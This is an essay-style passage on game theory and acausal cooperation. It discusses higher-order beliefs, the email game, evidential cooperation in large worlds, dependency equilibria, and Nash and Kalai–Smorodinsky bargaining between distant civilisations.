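*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) reaches a similar result with a mediator who informs both players in the same way. If the mediator's message to each hunter has an independent 10% chance of getting lost, a hunter who receives one thinks there is a 90% chance that the other did too, so climbing is again worth 0.7 and the hunters can coordinate without common knowledge. The automatic confirmations prevented coordination because they made each hunter think the other was fairly likely to be one step closer to the Ann who sees no deer.

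### Two theorems about finite descriptions

Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved in 2007 that cutting the belief hierarchy short can cause this problem at any depth. For any type, any act that is rationalizable for it, and any number n, there is another type with almost the same beliefs up to order n for which that act is the only rationalizable one. The theorem assumes that the number of acts is finite and that, for each act, some possible payoffs make it strictly best whatever the other players do. The players needn't consider those payoffs likely.

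In a stag hunt, for example, a hunter who likes venison gets 4 if both hunt stag, 0 for hunting stag alone, and 3 for hunting hare regardless of what the other does. A type 0 hunter dislikes venison and always hunts hare. Type 1 likes venison but thinks there is a 30% chance that the other hunter is type 0. Hunting stag is then worth at most 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 to type 1, less than the 3 from hare, so type 1 hunts hare. Type 2 is sure that both hunters like venison but thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is type 1, so type 2 hunts hare for the same reason.

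Type 10's first nine orders of belief are the same as if it were common knowledge that both hunters like venison, but type 10 still hunts hare. A second chain could start with a hunter who can't stand hare. Each later type thinks there is an 80% chance that the other hunter is the previous type. Hunting stag is then worth at least 3.2 to every type in the chain, so they all hunt stag. Someone who knows only a hunter's first nine orders of belief can't tell which chain the hunter belongs to.

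The theorem gives no reason to expect cooperation from a causal decision theorist who knows the payoffs of the donation game. Cooperating isn't rationalizable for that player, whatever they believe about the other player's beliefs.

A year earlier, Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and Stephen Morris had published a more encouraging result. They counted two types as close in a given game if nearly the same acts are reasonable for both, and they allowed a reasonable act to fall slightly short of the best. They proved that types from models with only finitely many types can approximate any type as closely as one likes in this sense.

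The two results are compatible because a finite model needn't cut the hierarchy of beliefs at a fixed order. Suppose Ann's computer has sent ten messages. A model in which the computers stop after 40 messages in total has only a few dozen types, and Ann still stays at home in it. The model works because it includes the type of Ann who sees no deer, and the argument for staying at home starts from that type. Keeping only the first five orders of Ann's beliefs would leave that type out.

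So some finite description is good enough, but to find it the modeller has to know what is at the far end of the chain. Which description works may also depend on the game. The hunters can build the right model because they know how their computers work, whereas the forest-lovers know nothing comparable about the music-lovers' doubts.

### Which games tolerate a summary

How far a doubt can spread depends on the payoffs. In the stag hunt, it spread if each type thought there was just over a 25% chance that the other was the type before it. Suppose an evidential theorist in the donation game thinks with probability q that its counterpart will defect whatever it does. Then Δ is at most 1 − q, even if the counterpart otherwise does exactly what the evidential theorist does. The doubt therefore forces defection at each step only if q is at least 1 − c/b.

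With b = 3, the doubt at each step must reach 2/3 to rule out cooperation, so the 53% doubts in the electronic mail game would be too weak. The threshold falls to 1/3 with b = 1.5 and to 9% with b = 1.1. A trade with a large benefit relative to its cost can therefore withstand stronger remote doubts as well as less accurate predictions.

Doubts far up the chain of expectations also matter less when players can adjust their choices gradually. Suppose each of Harsanyi's two firms raises its price by 50 cents for every dollar it expects the other's price to rise. If one firm makes an $8 error five steps up the chain, its own price changes by only 8 × 0.5⁵ = $0.25, so it can ignore higher-order expectations and lose very little. The hunters, however, must either climb or not, so a small change in a forecast near the threshold can reverse their decision.

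Errors are more dangerous when the counterpart benefits from them. In the stag hunt, two hunters who both want to hunt stag have no reason to mislead each other. In the donation game, B gains 3 if A overestimates Δ and cooperates, so B does best by fitting A's description of a reliable partner and then defecting. The music-lovers can't test the forest-lovers' summary the way the Go adversaries tested KataGo, but they might work out which properties the forest-lovers would look for. A defector could easily fit the description "has studied superrationality". A description of the reasoning behind the music-lovers' decision would be harder to fit without cooperating, but the forest-lovers would need to know much more about the music-lovers to use it.

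## Does reasoning about a population remove the regress?

The forest-lovers know too little about the music-lovers to describe how they reason. They might do better to reason about the whole population of civilisations that could trade in this way, as Critch argues in *acausal normalcy*. He thinks trading with one counterpart at a time is inefficient, and that a civilisation should instead work out what the population as a whole values and produce that, so that many others reward it at once.

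Critch adds that each civilisation has some influence over what the population values or tolerates. It can support norms against actions that harm bystanders, or refuse certain kinds of trade, like a country imposing an embargo. His main candidate for a widely shared norm is respect for boundaries, meaning that outsiders should cross fences, firewalls, national borders and the like only with consent. Anyone can find such boundaries, so a civilisation that considers a norm about them can easily imagine many others considering it too.

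### Predicting a society without modelling its members

One reader compared Critch's proposal to the way we predict human societies. Concepts such as government, culture and economy let us predict roughly what people will do without modelling each person. A rough simulation of all civilisations together might likewise show which deals to make.

A large population helps remove the regress, which began because B's choice depended on a forecast of A in particular. If 10,000 civilisations each cooperate with probability 0.6, independently of one another, the share that cooperates will almost certainly be between 58% and 62%. A can predict that share without predicting any particular civilisation, and the others don't have to predict A, because one civilisation hardly affects the total.

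Oesterheld makes a related claim about superrationality, which he describes as a special case of acausal trade. He says the agents don't have to model each other explicitly, because what they know "directly" implies that their decisions are correlated.

Another reader doubted that there are useful generalisations about such a population, and suspected that trading with arbitrary partners requires perfectly accurate simulations. The first reader conceded that some of the better arguments for such generalisations depend on the physics of our universe, which civilisations in other universes may not share. A third pointed out that the population may consist mostly of AI systems that civilisations built by accident, and that these systems' values are even harder to guess.

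### Is the recursion only hidden?

A commenter on *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* quotes Oesterheld's remark and disagrees with it. To know that the correlation holds, A needs reasons to think it still holds once A takes it into account. The commenter says that finding such reasons takes complicated recursive reasoning.

Suppose two planets are alike except that the inhabitants of the first reason about ECL and those of the second don't. The first group may decide to cooperate because the two groups are so similar. But they reached this decision through the one kind of reasoning the groups don't share, so the two groups' decisions may no longer be correlated. The first group therefore has to ask whether their current reasoning is correlated with the second group's. The commenter expects that answering this would look much like ordinary acausal trade.

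A respondent in the same discussion conceded that ECL is "kind of recursive", because A's reasons for expecting B to cooperate often include what B expects of A, but argued that ECL doesn't strictly require this. For example, if A believed that a certain rock was more likely to fall when A cooperated, A could act on that belief even though the rock doesn't predict anyone's behavior.

The rock example shows that a counterpart can be correlated with A without predicting A. A more useful example is an exact copy, which will do whatever A does regardless of what the two conclude about their correlation. A therefore doesn't need to investigate further, and Oesterheld's remark is right about copies.

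The argument is less convincing for counterparts who are only similar to A, and Treutlein sees no principled distinction between ECL and acausal trade. A has to work out what B, a similar but not identical decision process, would do, while B is trying to work out the same thing about A. A therefore can't form its beliefs about B before making its choice. For example, if A commits to responding to B in a certain way, this may change what A should believe about B.

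The share of agents who decide as A does, λ, can depend on what agents believe about λ. Suppose 60% of a class of agents accept the argument for superrationality and will cooperate if they estimate that λ is above 1/3. If they all estimate it the same way, they all make the same choice and λ is 0.6. But if each uses its own rules of thumb, and half of them happen to get an estimate above 1/3, A's decision to cooperate is almost no evidence of what the others will do. λ is then close to zero, even though they all accept the same argument. To estimate λ, A therefore has to know how similarly the others estimate it.

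The class can also change with A's choice. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* describes the class of civilisations that try to cooperate as "dynamic rather than static". A civilisation that joins adds one member to the class, and its joining is also evidence that similar civilisations join. If it makes only a superficial effort, that is evidence that the others do the same.

### Two rates that both fit

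Knowing exactly what kinds of agent make up a population may not be enough to predict how many will cooperate. Suppose 20% always cooperate, 20% never do, and the other 60% cooperate if they expect at least half of the population to. If these conditional cooperators all expect a rate of 80%, they cooperate, and the 20% who always do bring the rate to 80%. If they all expect 20%, they defect and the rate is 20%. Either expectation comes true, and the mix of agents gives no reason to predict one over the other.

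A can finish the calculation within two steps by starting from a guess and seeing where it leads. A guess of 50% leads to 80%, which leads to 80% again. A guess of 49% leads to 20% and stays there. The answer therefore depends on the starting guess, much as predictions in level-k models depend on what level 0 does.

A larger population doesn't help. If A thinks both rates are equally likely, its average forecast is 50%, which is wrong by 30 percentage points whether there are a hundred civilisations or a billion. A commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* says that correlated agents tend to err in the same direction. Large numbers therefore even out the differences between agents only once A has fixed the factors they share. Here, the shared factor is what the conditional cooperators expect.

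With other populations, only one cooperation rate fits. If at least half always cooperated, the conditional cooperators could count on a majority and would cooperate too. If fewer than half were willing to cooperate, even conditionally, no majority would be possible and the conditional cooperators would defect.

The problem can also disappear if the conditional cooperators don't all wait for the same signal. Suppose they make up 60% as before, but the rates they require are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If they all expect a rate x, a share x of them cooperates, and the overall rate is

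0.2 + 0.6x.

This equals x only when x is 50%, and every starting guess leads there. A guess of 0% leads to 20%, then 32%, then 39%, while a guess of 100% leads to 80%, then 68%, then 61%.

Critch's norms may be more like the first population. In *acausal normalcy*, he says that what most civilisations do helps determine which norms they agree on, and that those norms affect what most of them do. He accepts this circularity as a normal part of discovering and inventing norms. But if many civilisations follow a norm only when most others do, following it and ignoring it may both be stable.

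A conditional cooperator who reasons evidentially can answer this by treating its own conclusion as evidence about what the other conditional cooperators will conclude, provided they all form their expectations by the same reasoning. Suppose it plays the donation game with a random member of the population. If it cooperates, the cooperation rate is 80%, and cooperating is worth 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4. If it defects, the rate is 20%, and defecting is worth 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. It should therefore cooperate, and so should all the others who reason this way.

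But if only half of the conditional cooperators reason this way, and the rest expect a cooperation rate of 20%, the actual rate is at most 50%. Cooperating is then worth 0.5 and defecting is still worth 0.6, so the argument fails. To use the argument, a civilisation has to know how many of the others are using it.

### Almost any fair or unfair deal can be an equilibrium

The evidential answer also relies on the higher rate being better for all the conditional cooperators. When the gains from trade can be divided in many ways, civilisations may prefer different divisions.

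Treutlein's model uses Spohn's dependency equilibrium, in which each player's act is the best choice when treated as evidence about what the others will do. Spohn proved a folk theorem for these equilibria in two-player games, and Treutlein extends it to games with many players and types. By the extended theorem, a plan is a dependency equilibrium if every type does at least as well under it as in some ordinary equilibrium, where players treat each other's acts as fixed.

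For any such plan, the proof gives each player the belief that the others will follow the plan if that player does, and will return to the ordinary equilibrium if that player does anything else. Given these beliefs, no player can do better by departing from the plan.

Suppose the planets in the donation game can give part of a donation. If A gives a share x and B gives a share y, A's payoff is 3y − x and B's is 3x − y. In the ordinary equilibrium neither gives anything and both get 0. The theorem therefore covers every deal in which neither planet gives more than three times as much as the other. Here are three of them:

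| A gives | B gives | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 100% | 40% | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| 40% | 100% | 2.6 | 0.2 |

Each deal is an equilibrium if both planets believe that giving any other amount means getting nothing. But if each planet expects the deal that favours it, both give 40% and get only 0.8.

Under each of the three deals in the table, neither planet can do better without making the other worse off, so avoiding waste is not enough to determine the deal. By contrast, a reader of *acausal normalcy* took ECL to imply a single best compromise, and thought that anyone who departs from it misses possible gains.

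Treutlein concludes that the equilibrium concept does little to narrow down what players should believe about one another, even though it assumes shared beliefs. He considers that assumption too restrictive without repeated interaction or mutual simulation. The forest-lovers have to predict which deal the music-lovers will choose, and the music-lovers will want to choose the deal they expect the forest-lovers to choose. The same regress therefore arises when players choose between deals instead of between "cooperate" and "defect".

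### Nash's rule as a focal point

People who can't communicate often coordinate on a focal point, an option they choose because it stands out. Treutlein suggests that Nash's bargaining rule, which selects the deal with the largest product of gains, could be a focal point for distant civilisations. Several sets of plausible axioms lead to this rule. In a model where two sides take turns making offers and the talks might collapse each time, the deal also approaches Nash's as the chance of collapse approaches zero. Small errors about what each side can produce change the result only slightly.

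Nash's rule also leaves everyone at least as well off as they would be with no deal, which isn't true of every rule. Oesterheld suggested rescaling the utility functions to have the same variance, then maximising their sum. In Treutlein's counterexample, this rule makes one player give up 1 so that another gains 3, and the first gets nothing in return.

In the donation game, the two sides are in identical positions, so any rule that treats them equally and wastes nothing requires both to give everything. When the sides differ, such rules can give different answers. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that everyone should get the same fraction of the most they could have gained. Suppose two planets love forests, a third loves music, and they have one unit of gain to divide between forests and music. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives half to each cause. Nash's rule counts the gain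 of each forest-loving planet separately, so forests get two-thirds.

Treutlein prefers Nash's rule and reports that Google Scholar searches find more than ten times as many papers on it. He concedes that this may be partly because Nash is more famous and published first, which would not influence civilisations that have never heard of him. Many of them might still discover the rule early, because multiplying the gains is simple. But Treutlein says that expecting others to look for plausible axioms and find the same ones is a judgement of psychological plausibility, which he does not support with a game-theoretic analysis.

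Civilisations that all use Nash's rule could still calculate different deals, because they may choose different baselines. The baseline is the outcome without a deal, and they measure gains from it. The obvious baseline is the outcome when everyone pursues only their own values. Nash proposed another, based on the threats each side would choose to improve its bargaining position. In one of Treutlein's examples, both players get 3 if each does what is best for itself. With the threat baseline, Nash's rule gives one player 2.5 and the other 4.75, so the first would have been better off without a deal.

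Even "doing nothing" can be ambiguous. In an example from *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a counterpart can pay $1 to give us $10, give us $1 at no cost to itself, or give us nothing. If it regards giving us nothing as the default and we regard giving us $1 as the default, we will disagree about how much it has done for us.

The civilisations also have to agree on who is part of the deal. Treutlein gives an example in which two players can secure 5 each by cooperating only with each other. If they include a third who can do little for them, Nash's rule gives them 4.33 each and the third player 5.67, so the first two have a reason to leave the third out. He proves that if payoffs add up across players and those left out don't make threats, there is a deal that no group would want to leave. Nash's rule doesn't always select such a deal.

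*Evidential cooperation in large worlds* acknowledges that choosing a compromise is hard, but suggests that a more abstract choice might make it easier. Civilisations with very different options could all commit to benefiting the combined values of the agents they cooperate with. A commenter doubts that such a commitment would carry over to later decisions. If a civilisation that made it later considers a costly act that would mainly help others, it will decide in its own particular circumstances. Its decision may then be evidence only about others in similar circumstances, and no longer about everyone who considered the original commitment.

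### Where each approach stops

Every approach takes something as given at the point where it stops asking what others expect.

| Approach | What it takes as given | When A could know it |
|---|---|---|
| Level-k models | What a level-0 player does | A can test players like B |
| Types | The shared prior over types | Both players have the same records of similar agents |
| Contracts | The choice of contract | One contract is much simpler than the others |
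| Bargaining | The rule, the baseline and the participants | The sides are in symmetrical positions |
| Superrationality and ECL | The reference class | B is nearly a copy of A |

Level-0 behaviour and the distribution of tastes don't depend on what B expects of A, so A can study them without restarting the regress. Among people, experiments and records usually make both easier to predict than one person's choice. The forest-lovers have no such data, so for them both are about as hard to predict as the music-lovers' decision.

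The bargaining rule is probably the easiest of these for distant civilisations to know, because they can derive the main candidates from mathematics without observing anyone. The baseline and the list of participants are harder to know, since they depend on what others can do and whom they would include. Even a civilisation that knew all three would need a reason to think the music-lovers will do their part.

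Predicting which contract a civilisation will choose is often no easier than predicting how B will act. A civilisation wants to run the contract it expects others to run, so unless one contract is far simpler than the rest, predicting the civilisation's choice requires predicting what it expects others to choose.

For most counterparts, it is equally hard for A to know whether B belongs to the reference class, because membership depends on whether B will settle this question the same way A does. Near-copies are the exception, because A may know that B has the same design and information without knowing what either of them will decide.
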